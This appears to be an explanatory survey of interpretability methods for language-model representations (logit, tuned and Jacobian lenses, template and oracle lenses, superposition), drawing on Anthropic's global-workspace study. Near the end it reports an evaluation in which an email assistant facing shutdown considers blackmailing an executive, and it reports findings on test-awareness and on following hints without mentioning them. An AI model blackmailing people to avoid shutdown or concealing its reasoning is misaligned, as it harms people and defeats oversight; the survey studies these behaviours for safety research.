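# Criteria for interpreting neural network representations beyond token-level mapping

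## Representations, tokens and what counts as interpreting them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. Much of it concerns representations, which are internal states that carry information about the input or about the network's own computation. A language model such as Claude or GPT-2 holds these states as long lists of numbers that people can't understand by looking at them, so researchers need a rule for deciding when they have interpreted one. A common rule is the token-level criterion, under which a representation is interpretable if it maps to one or a few recognisable tokens, the words and pieces of words from which the model builds text. Whether that rule is too strict, and what might replace it, depends on how a language model converts text to numbers and back.

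### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a stack of similar layers. For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to supply the next word, but the prompt does not name the animal.

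A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A short, common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is split into several. For Claude, "crookedly" ends in the tokens "ook" and "edly". The model then looks up each token's row in the embedding matrix, which has a row of *d* numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. At this stage, the numbers at "webs" encode little more than which word it is.

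The layers do the rest of the work by addition. In each layer an attention module carries information between positions, so that the position of "is" can take in something from "animal", "spins" and "webs". A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. MLPs often retrieve stored facts, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update for token *i* at layer *l* as

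$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where *h* is the vector, *a* the output of the attention module and *f* the output of the MLP. (The formula leaves out some normalisation steps.) Each layer adds to the vector and none replaces it. The vector at any depth therefore equals the original embedding plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs have written so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

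After the final layer, the model multiplies the residual-stream vector at the last position, "is", by the unembedding matrix, which has a column of *d* numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The product is one score per token, and Claude gives "8" the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the model draws its next token from them (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024).

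This process uses the vocabulary only at the input and the output. In between, the arithmetic doesn't require vectors to correspond to tokens. But if a model reaches "8" by first identifying the animal, rather than by a shortcut from webs and legs to a number, its middle layers must contain some information about spiders.

### Vectors, directions and codes

An activation vector is the list of numbers a network holds at one layer and one position while it processes an input. A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a *d*-dimensional space, and researchers take most of their vocabulary from this geometric view. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among the *d* numbers. The inner product measures how far a vector extends along a direction, and is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For the vector (2, 1, 0) and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), that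 gives 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, points out that each neuron defines its own direction. For instance, the inner product of a vector with (1, 0, 0) is the value of the first neuron. In the unembedding step, a token's score is the inner product of the final vector with that token's column.

A feature is a property of the input or the computation that a network represents, such as "this passage is in Spanish". Researchers often model a feature as a direction in activation space, so that the inner product of an activation vector with that direction measures how strongly the feature is present.

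Feature directions may or may not coincide with single neurons. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called a scheme that uses one computing element for each entity a "local representation". Such a code is easy to understand because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge. In a distributed code, a pattern of activity over many elements represents each entity, and each element helps represent many entities.

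*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) illustrates the difference between local, compositional and dense codes with an example taken from a 1989 paper by Thorpe, in which a network must represent objects in four colours and four shapes. A local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each combination. A compositional code needs eight, four for the colours and four for the shapes, and a green square activates one of each. A dense code needs only four, because four on-off neurons have sixteen possible patterns, one for each combination. No single neuron in the dense code has a meaning by itself, and a weighted sum of the four cannot in general pick out "green" or "square".

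People call both the compositional and the dense code distributed, but Olah argues that they have very different properties. The compositional code divides into parts that a person can name. The dense code is an extreme case of superposition, in which a network represents more features than its space has dimensions. Even the compositional code is ambiguous about which colour goes with which shape, because a red circle beside a blue square activates the same four neurons as a blue circle beside a red square. Bau recounts that Hinton and colleagues met the same ambiguity when they tried to encode two points on a plane at once.

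### Observation and intervention

Researchers gather two kinds of evidence about activation vectors. The first is observation, which records a vector while the network runs and relates it to something else. For example, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the vector. They can also use vocabulary projection, which scores an internal vector against every token in the vocabulary. Its simplest form, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix to a vector from a layer before the last. In the spider prompt, a refined version of this method ranks "spider" near the top in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

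That finding is suggestive, but it would look the same if "spider" were a by-product that no later layer uses. An intervention can test whether later layers use it. The researcher changes the activation partway through the run, lets the remaining layers finish, and compares the output with the original. To change the activation, the researcher may add a multiple of some direction, remove the vector's component along that direction, or substitute values from another run.

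For the spider prompt, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports swapping the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the vector while leaving the rest of it unchanged. The model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". Across 50 prompts with a similar unspoken middle step, such swaps made the predicted new answer the top one in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

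A successful intervention can still have more than one explanation. The "spider" direction might contain a trace of "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly and shown nothing about a middle step. The experimenters checked this by also swapping the answers themselves and comparing the depths at which the two swaps worked. If the trace explained the result, both should have worked at the same depth, but the swap of the middle step took effect about 17 percent earlier. This is good evidence that the model computes the animal before the number.

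Successful steering is weaker evidence about how completely the "spider" direction captures the model's representation of spiders. Barez and colleagues make the general point with the example of refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but this does not rule out that other structures in the same network also govern refusal.

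### Content, use and intelligibility

Asking whether a representation is interpretable can mean asking at least three things: what the vector carries information about (content), whether the network's later computation depends on that information (use), or whether a person can understand and check a statement of the content (intelligibility). Writers often combine these in a single definition. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it, which covers content and use, and they reserve the term for concepts that humans can interpret, which adds intelligibility. This definition reasonably describes a complete success, but it is less helpful for a vector that meets one part of it and fails another.

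Content in the thinnest sense requires only statistical dependence. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age because the two vary together by natural law, whether or not anyone counts the rings. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses this example to separate statistical dependence from representation proper, in which a system's operations are sensitive to what a state is about. Similar cases occur in neural networks. In Olah's local code, a probe can predict "red" perfectly by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, although the network has no feature for red. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe much work with probes as relying on the strong assumption that a model represents a property if and only if a classifier can consistently predict that property from its activations. In Olah's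 example, this assumption implies that the network represents red, which Olah regards as wrong.

Some philosophers therefore define representation partly by use. In a 2023 paper on language processing, Harding requires that the system use the information to perform its task and that the state be able to misrepresent its object. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes both requirements, arguing that tying the definition to a particular task makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory, and that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. However representation is defined, interpreting a vector requires different evidence for its content than for its use, so the dispute has limited bearing on that work.

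The Claude experiments show that a model can represent information in a vector without using that vector for a given task. The researchers gave the model passages in languages such as Spanish and set several tasks on each. The name of the language appeared in the vocabulary readout at similar rates across tasks. They then swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. When asked to name the language, the model now answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The model clearly had information about the language in every task, but the particular representation found by the readout affected its output in only some of them. A claim about use therefore has to specify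 both the vector and the task.

Character counts showed the opposite pattern. Claude can continue a text whose lines all break near the same column, which requires some record of the current line's length. While it did this, no number tokens appeared in the readout, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When Claude was asked for the length of a line, it answered "46", number tokens appeared at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer to "65". The network therefore used a quantity during the line-breaking task that did not appear among the readout's tokens.

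Intelligibility depends on people as well as on the network. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can recur across contexts, and they allow that some concepts have no natural human description. A network could rely heavily on such a concept, and an intervention could prove it, even if nobody could put the concept into words. An appealing label can also be false, and checking it means testing a consequence that follows from it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, did this with vectors that seemed to hold intermediate results in arithmetic problems. They changed a number in the problem and checked whether the decoded result changed to the correct new value.

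Davies and Khakzar distinguish semantic interpretation, the study of what a network represents, from algorithmic interpretation, the study of how it gets from one representation to the next. The discussion so far doesn't cover algorithmic interpretation. A person could know exactly what "spider" does in the prompt about webs and still not know how the layers look up the number of legs.

### What the token-level criterion tests

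A criterion for interpreting representations combines a procedure that turns the vector into something a researcher can examine with a condition that the result must meet. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's main test, the procedure projects each vector onto the vocabulary and keeps the ten highest-scoring tokens. The condition is that the numbers in a known correct solution appear among those tokens, with the inputs to each step appearing before its result. In one version, the inputs may also come from the question itself. To check whether the condition was so loose that anything would pass, they also searched for solutions to unrelated problems. Even with five such solutions to choose from for each problem, they found a match in only 2% to 8% of cases.

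The result is evidence about content and, because the output is a list of numbers and words, about intelligibility. It does not settle whether the model uses that content. Dilgren and Wiegreffe call the evidence correlational and note that a solution found in the vectors may play no part in the model's answer. A probe also gives evidence about content, but it needs no readable output beyond the label its designer chose. Swapping activations tests use, but only after someone has proposed what the vector represents. Two tests can therefore disagree about the same vector even when both work as intended.

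Tokens are appealing because people can read words without another tool. Anyone who sees "spider" in a readout can compare it with the prompt and judge whether it fits, while a probe or an intervention needs an explanation of how it works. People also already use words to oversee language models. Many models write out their intermediate steps before they answer, and this text has helped users decide how far to trust the result, although it does not always match the underlying computation.

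Latent reasoning models feed vectors back into themselves as intermediate steps instead of writing those steps as text. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report growing safety concerns about such models and calls to preserve reasoning in words. If the vectors map to tokens, an overseer can recover something close to the missing steps. If they do not, they count as uninterpretable under the token-level criterion, whether they hold nothing of interest, something that would take a sentence to state, or something nobody has a word for.

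## Reading a representation as a list of vocabulary tokens

Every activation vector in the residual stream has the same length as the final vector, which the model converts into token scores. A researcher can therefore apply that conversion early. The blogger nostalgebraist did this with GPT-2 in 2020 and called the method the logit lens, after the logits, a model's raw token scores before the softmax. For a vector *h* from any layer, it computes

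$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h))$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and norm is the normalisation that the model applies just before it. Every token receives a probability, namely the one it would have if the model skipped all the remaining layers.

Skipping the later layers makes sense only if a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. This is plausible because layers only add to the residual stream, and the assumption works well in late layers but fails in earlier ones. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic apply the logit lens to a prompt that Claude answers with "red" after identifying the planet Mars. In the upper layers, "Mars" and then "red" rank first. Below about 58% of the network's depth, the top entries are fragments such as "vah" and "valea". Under the token-level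 criterion, those lower-layer vectors would count as uninterpretable, but the conversion to tokens could equally be at fault.

### Two corrections to the logit lens

In 2023 Belrose, Furman and colleagues proposed the tuned lens, which inserts a learned correction for each layer *l*:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l))$$

Training chooses the matrix *A* and the bias *b* so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This corrects the mismatch between layers, and the tuned lens predicts Claude's output better than the logit lens does at every depth. But the training objective rewards a good guess whatever its basis. If a vector shows only that the answer should be a colour, the tuned lens scores best by predicting the most likely colour, even if the model hasn't yet identified the planet the prompt describes. On the Mars prompt, it ranks "red"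 first from 38% of the depth onwards, and such predictions displace the tokens that would show the intermediate step.

Gurnee and colleagues describe this as skipping ahead to the output. They also found that in the first third of the network, the matrix *A* barely changes the vector, so almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from *b*. Since *b* is the same for every input, a researcher learns nothing more about the vector from a better prediction at those depths.

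Their own correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how the later layers respond to the vector. A small change to the vector at layer *l* and position *t* passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vectors at *t* and at every later position *t′*. The Jacobian is the matrix of these sensitivities: each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of the earlier vector. The J-lens uses its average,

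$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, and then computes

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l))$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the calculation stops one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes added noise. Replacing $J_l$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

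A toy example shows what the correction does. Suppose activation space has two dimensions, the two numbers of the final vector are the scores for "spider" and "web", and the later layers swap the two numbers. A middle-layer vector (0, 3) will then end up as (3, 0), which gives "spider" the higher score, but the logit lens scores (0, 3) directly and returns "web". The Jacobian of a swap is the same swap, so the J-lens turns (0, 3) into (3, 0) and returns "spider". Real layers are not linear, and their Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, so the J-lens can only be approximate.

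Averaging over prompts also preserves a direction's general effect on the model's output while diluting effects specific to one prompt. In a single prompt about spiders' legs, a push along the "spider" direction makes "8" more likely. Across a thousand unrelated prompts, few of them about legs, the same push mainly makes the word "spider" more likely. Including later positions matters because a model may retrieve information before using it. For example, it can retrieve a famous athlete's sport when it processes the athlete's name, long before the sport is relevant to the next word.

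The researchers compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt had a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. The J-lens recovered these words best on all six sets. Its margin over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and word associations, and substantial on the other four sets, which included rhyming verse and arithmetic. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on verse and associations, where the next token at the tested position was a line break or a full stop. The J-lens also performed better when the researchers removed the intermediate word's direction from the vector. On the two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction disturbed Claude's output about twice as much as removing the direction given by either of the other lenses.

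### What counts as a pass

A lens ranks the whole vocabulary, but someone still has to decide which ranking makes the vector interpretable. The strictest rule requires the expected token to rank first, while a looser rule accepts it anywhere in the top *k*. Gurnee and colleagues choose different values of *k* for different experiments. A concept that Claude is supposed to keep in mind while copying a sentence must rank first, the name of a passage's language must be in the top 3, a grammatical label in the top 10, and a word from a memorised list in the top 25. Each choice may suit its experiment, but "the token appears in the readout" doesn't mean the same thing in all of them.

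The result also depends on how many layers the researcher searches. In one experiment, Claude read a list of unrelated words, and the researchers counted a word as present if it reached the top 25 at any layer in a broad middle band. At any point in the list, about six of the words read so far were present. When the researchers searched only one layer, the count fell to one or two. The band contains about 14 of the 25 layers they sampled, and each layer contributes 25 tokens, so up to 350 different tokens could qualify at one position. A search this wide needs a control, and the researchers used a set of words that never appeared in the prompt.

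The choice of layer can change the content of the readout as well as its clarity. In one example, Claude was copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while under an instruction to work out 3² − 2 silently. At the token "ook", the J-lens readout contained "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven". In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the next token to copy. Whether the position represents nine therefore depends on the layer, and a researcher who looked only at the last layer would conclude that the model was only copying.

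For arithmetic, a separate experiment supports the J-lens's readings of the depths at which intermediate results appear. Claude Opus 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by first getting 21 and then 42. The J-lens ranks 21 first at about 71% of the model's depth and 42 first at about 79%. The researchers then altered each number without using the lens, by adding the difference between the average activations for two values. Altering 21 changed the answer only near 71% depth, and altering 42 changed it only near 79%.

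In roughly the first third of the network, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Either those layers hold little that the model could put into words, or the averaged Jacobian fails so far from the output. To investigate, Gurnee and colleagues mixed the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and fed Claude the results. In early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the depth, where J-lens readouts become coherent, the activation switched abruptly between the two countries' patterns. This measurement didn't rely on the J-lens, so something in the model changes at that depth. Earlier layers may still hold content the model could put into words, but in a form the lens can't read.

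There is a further way to pass, which considers the vector as a whole. Multiplying $W_U$ by $J_l$ gives one direction per token, its J-lens vector. The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation space has dimensions, so some weighted sum of J-lens vectors can reproduce virtually any activation, meaningful or not. A test that allowed all such sums would pass everything. The researchers therefore permit only a few tokens and no negative amounts:

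$$h \approx \sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

Here $v_i$ is the J-lens vector of token *i*, $c_i$ is its coefficient and *S* is the chosen set of tokens. The J-space is the set of all vectors that such sums can produce exactly. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in that set. A search procedure called gradient pursuit finds this point approximately.

Several spellings of one word have similar directions, so they can fill the top of a ranked list together, whereas a sparse sum gains little from a second spelling. To set *k*, the researchers kept adding tokens until the next one improved the approximation no more than a random direction would. The median *k* in the middle layers was about 25.

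Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the J-space's capacity at a few dozen concepts. That figure is easy to overinterpret. The technical version is more careful and notes that several J-lens vectors may jointly represent one concept. For example, after Claude has read only the word "shark", the readout already includes "whale", "fish" and "submarine".

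### Swapping one token's direction for another's

The strongest evidence for token readings comes from interventions. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the readout. They then swapped the amounts of two tokens, as in the spider prompt. If the matrix *V* holds the two J-lens vectors, the amounts are $c = V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of *V*, and the new vector is

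$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where σ exchanges the two entries of *c*. After a swap of "Soccer" for "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five likeliest outputs in 88% of trials, although the researchers had chosen only items that started outside the top ten.

This shows that J-lens vectors can control a report, but another representation of the same concept might control it just as well. The researchers therefore built concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the activation just before Claude replied to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each resulting vector into a J-space component of at most 16 tokens and a remainder, then repeated the swaps with each part. The J-space component held a median of only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance,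 but swapping it put the new item in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

A similar experiment tested silent reasoning with 90 two-step questions. The researchers averaged activations over different prompts that implied the same unspoken middle step, then split the result in the same way. The J-space component, which accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance, changed the top answer as predicted in 61% of trials, about as often as swapping the tokens' own vectors (60%). The remainder did so in 28% of trials, far more often than in the naming task, so it must be relevant to reasoning.

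The researchers argue that even this effect passes through the J-space. When they held the relevant token amounts at their original values throughout the run, the remainder's success rate fell from 28% to 6%, and in the naming task it fell to zero. Later layers may use the remainder to reconstruct the concept in token form, which holding the amounts fixed would prevent. But fixing the amounts also keeps the original concept in place, where it competes with the new one. The result therefore clearly shows that the answer follows the token form when the two disagree, but it is weaker evidence about what the remainder could do if nothing conflicted with it.

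### How a small part of a vector can decide a report

A component's share of the variance is its squared length divided by the squared length of the whole vector, with both averaged over cases. This share measures the component's size, while its influence depends on which directions the later layers respond to.

In the vector (1, 3.6), the first entry accounts for about 7% of the sum of squares. If a later step takes the inner product of this vector with (1, 0), the result is 1 and depends only on the first entry, so changing the 3.6 has no effect on it. The larger entry may matter a great deal to some other step, such as one that tracks grammar.

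Claude's later layers respond more strongly to some directions than to others. Gurnee and colleagues found that MLPs in the middle of the network amplify J-lens vectors roughly ten times as much as random directions, but they amplify random directions about as much as the directions that individual neurons write to. A small component in a direction that the next layers amplify can therefore have more effect than a larger component in a direction they amplify less.

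Two features of the experiments limit the conclusion. First, the researchers scaled all the swaps in the naming task to the same magnitude. A component with 6% to 7% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so the contrast between 59% and 5% shows that the token part has more effect per unit of length, but not which part has more effect at its natural size. Second, the J-lens selects directions by their average effect on the model's output. The researchers acknowledge that a strong effect on verbal reports is therefore partly a result of how the directions were selected. The results on silent reasoning are less open to this objection because the middle step never appears in the output.

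The researchers also measured how much of the variance in an ordinary activation its strongest J-lens vectors explain beyond what the same number of random directions would. This figure did not exceed 10% at any layer. A readout can therefore identify the concept that determines Claude's answer and still leave nine-tenths of the activation's variance unexplained.

### Information without a token

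The J-lens leaves out some information that Claude uses. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for properties such as past tense and removed the probes' J-space components. Past-tense sentences raised the tense probe's output by six standard deviations, while "past" remained far down the lens ranking. Conversely, when Claude was told to imagine that some JavaScript was written in Python, "python" rose in the readout, but the probe for Python code barely moved. A token can therefore appear in the readout because the model was told to think about something, even when the model's encoding of the text is unchanged.

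To find out which abilities need the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They left in any token that was among the ten most likely outputs, to avoid deleting the answer itself. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and extracting answers from a passage hardly changed. The quality of translations, summaries and sonnets fell below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when Claude wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, perhaps because the written text held the intermediate results. The researchers describe the largely unaffected tasks as automatic, but say they can't predict whether a given task will need the J-space.

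Failed swaps are harder to interpret. In a test of general facts, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another and asked four kinds of question about each category. The swap produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. At normal strength, country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may have a working representation of seven that doesn't line up with the token "seven". The token-level test would fail in either case, but in the second the failure would come from a limitation of the vocabulary and would be little evidence of how Claude calculates.

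Even a successful readout only lists concepts, without showing how the model relates them. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together whether the model had linked the number to the spider's legs or merely had all three concepts active. At some positions, the top tokens make no sense to the researchers, who can't tell whether they reflect noise, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that nobody has recognised.

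### Concepts longer than one token

"Photosynthesis" is several tokens long in Claude's vocabulary, so it has no J-lens vector. When a question depended on the word as an unstated intermediate step, the closest token the J-lens could return was "phot". Calculating a Jacobian for the whole word is difficult because the probability of its later tokens depends on the model having already produced the earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues propose two workarounds.

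The template lens starts from about 12,700 common words. For each one, Claude writes short passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear and never use it. The researchers average the activations at the end of these passages and compute

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average for word *w*, μ and Σ are the mean and covariance over all passages, and λ is a small constant that stabilises the inverse. The result is the direction that best separates contexts leading up to *w* from other contexts. It resembles a J-lens vector for a mathematical reason. For normally distributed activations, Stein's lemma equates the average gradient of a function with the inverse covariance times the function's covariance with the activations. If the function is the probability of saying *w*, the gradient is close to what the J-lens measures and the other side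 is close to the template. Real activations are not normally distributed, so the match is inexact.

On 126 two-step questions whose middle step was one to four tokens long, the J-lens did well with single tokens and much worse as the concept grew longer. The template lens performed about equally at every length. Using it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven also changed Claude's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the first tokens, "tch" and "beeth", had not worked.

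The template lens has some of the same problems as earlier methods. Because it relies on correlations, it sometimes shows the model's eventual answer too early, as the tuned lens does. A few words also rank high in many transcripts where they have no evident relevance, and the researchers filter them out. In the final layer, the word that Claude was about to say reached the top ten only 67% of the time. Someone also has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and each word requires a few hundred runs of the model.

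The oracle lens uses phrases instead of a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The researchers trained a model to convert phrases into template vectors and froze it. They then trained a second model, the oracle, to propose phrases whose vectors, combined with non-negative weights, reconstruct as much of the activation as possible. In one test scenario, an email assistant learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The J-lens readout contained "black", the first token of "blackmail", while the oracle produced "personal leverage over him" at a word in the email's sign-off. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the oracle's phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variance after a rescaling that gives all directions equal weight, so the figure isn't comparable with the 10% limit for single tokens.

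These extensions make the token-level criterion less dependent on how a tokeniser divides words, but they also change what is being tested. A vector that fails with one vocabulary may pass with a larger one even though the network is unchanged, and a trained oracle is more flexible than a fixed matrix in finding a suitable phrase.

### Reviews and tests on other models

The main results come from Claude models, whose weights are not public. Anthropic released code, arranged a demonstration on open-weight models with the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, and invited commentaries from experts in neuroscience, philosophy and language-model interpretability. One interpretability researcher found the evidence for a shared working memory convincing, especially the experiments that swapped intermediate steps. But the researcher considered the J-lens only an approximation to that memory, likely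 to miss some concepts and falsely detect others. The researcher also saw no reason to regard the J-lens's token directions as the model's own units of thought.

The same review tested a simpler explanation of the two-step results. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might reach "Paris" by adding a general French direction to a general capital-city direction, without identifying France. If so, swapping the country should take effect no earlier than swapping the answer, but in Claude, swaps of the middle step took effect first. In a reproduction on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts the reviewer examined, so the evidence for a separate middle step is less consistent in Qwen than in Claude.

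Another objection is that removing a word's direction also makes the model less likely to write that word, which matters in experiments where the model writes at length. In the blackmail scenario, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Explicit remarks that the situation was a test fell from 71% of runs to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This may show that Claude had silently recognised the test, but a model that never writes "this is a test" may also reason differently from then on. The reviewer expected a real effect but thought the experiment did not separate the two causes.

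An informal but pre-registered test on Qwen2.5-7B examined whether J-lens readouts could detect that a model had followed a hint without mentioning it. The readouts scored 0.746 on new data, compared with 0.690 for a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin set in advance. The result supports using token lists to suggest hypotheses, but not yet relying on them as detectors.

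A replication on GPT-2 looks like a more direct contradiction. It measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next-token prediction on 60 new prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium (355 million), with a near tie at the remaining layer. In the small model's early layers, the J-lens typically ranked that prediction in the thousands, while the logit lens never ranked it lower than the forties.

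The choice of measure is enough to explain this part of the result, because Gurnee and colleagues found the same order in Claude when they tested agreement with the model's next-token predictions. The tuned lens came first and the J-lens last, behind the logit lens through most of the network. Yet the J-lens was the best of the three at recovering intermediate words. Correctly returning "spider" before the model has computed "8" doesn't improve a lens's score on a next-token test. The GPT-2 replication didn't test the recovery of intermediate words, so its results don't bear on the main claim for the J-lens.

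The replication's other results are harder to dismiss. The J-lens also did worse than the logit lens at predicting the tokens one to five places further on, and in the small model it gave those tokens probabilities thousands of times lower. This is still a test of prediction, and a vector can make a word more likely without that word being the one that follows. But the J-lens's average includes effects on later positions, so one might have expected it to do better. Too little data is probably not the cause, because the replication used 30 and then 150 sequences, and on Claude the J-lens beat the other lenses at recovering intermediate words with as few as 10.

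The replication also exposed a general weakness of ranking tests. When its author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the averaged Jacobian, the J-lens won at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top choice was always one of the same nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens can score well on a ranking test without revealing anything about the vector. A token-level test therefore has to check that different inputs give different readouts.

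Model size may still matter. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the J-space changes with scale, and their swaps of intermediate steps worked less often in Haiku than in the larger Claude models. On later tokens, the J-lens trailed by less in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small, but two small models don't establish a trend. The logit lens also works unusually well on the GPT-2 family, so a difference from Claude may not be due to size. Separating these explanations would require testing models of several sizes from more than one family on questions that have a known unspoken step and that even the smallest model can answer.

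## The argument that token mapping is too strict

Claude can keep track of a line's length without any number tokens appearing in the readout. The token-level criterion would class this record as uninterpretable, even though researchers can say what it is about. Cases like this suggest that the criterion is too strict. The full argument for that view also draws on superposition, and it is easier to assess as a list of premises:

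1. An activation vector is roughly a sum of directions, one for each active feature.
2. A model has more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions overlap.
3. Because of the overlap, comparing a vector with token directions can give a wrong or unreadable result.
4. Some features have no token, or do not line up with the token that names them.
5. People can understand at least some of those features in another way.

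The conclusion is that a representation can be interpretable without mapping to one or a few recognisable tokens. Overlap (premises 1 to 3) and missing tokens (premises 4 and 5) support it separately. Overlap supports it less than it seems to, because token directions can also overlap and still be readable.

### Features that add up

The idea that features add up is older than today's language models. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky defined a superpositional representation as one in which the vector for a combination is the sum of the vectors for its parts. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, write the definition as

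$$\Psi\Big(\bigwedge_i p_i\Big) = \sum_i \Psi(p_i)$$

where each $p_i$ is a statement, ∧ joins statements with "and", and Ψ gives the network's vector for a statement. To illustrate it, they gave an image-recognition network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The sum of the first two vectors was close to the third. The same held for photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together. Across ten further examples, adding the network's vectors predicted the combined picture better than a baseline did, while adding the raw pixels did not.

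This is a small test on a vision model. For language models, Barez and colleagues cite the success of linear probes and of steering along single directions as support for the weaker claim that some concepts correspond to directions. They treat the idea as an approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including features that interact nonlinearly. Circular features, for instance, need at least two dimensions. The first premise is reasonable for many features, but probably not for all.

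Smolensky's definition doesn't limit the number of features. Two features on two separate neurons satisfy it, and they don't overlap at all. In interpretability research, "superposition" usually adds the claim that there are more features than dimensions. (Work on latent reasoning also uses the word for a single vector that holds several candidate next steps, and *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) tests that separate idea.)

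### Why sparse features can share dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account of why a network would store more features than it has dimensions. The researchers trained a very small network to compress five input features into two numbers and then recover all five. Some features were more important than others, so errors on them counted more. The recovery step ended in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers then varied sparsity, the share of inputs in which a feature is zero.

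When features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

When features are sparse, two of them can share an axis with little interference by pointing in opposite directions. If only one is active, the reading for the other is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero, so sharing the axis does no harm. The two features cancel only when both are active, which happens in 4% of inputs if each is independently active in 20%. The network can therefore store an extra feature, with errors only in those few cases.

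The error comes from interference, the part of a feature's reading that other active features contribute. If *W* is a matrix with one column for each feature direction, the entries of $W^{\top}W$ are the inner products between the directions. Elhage and colleagues define superposition as the case in which this matrix has no inverse, which means that some different sets of feature strengths produce exactly the same vector. The pentagon is an example because its matrix is five-by-five but has rank two.

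### How many directions fit

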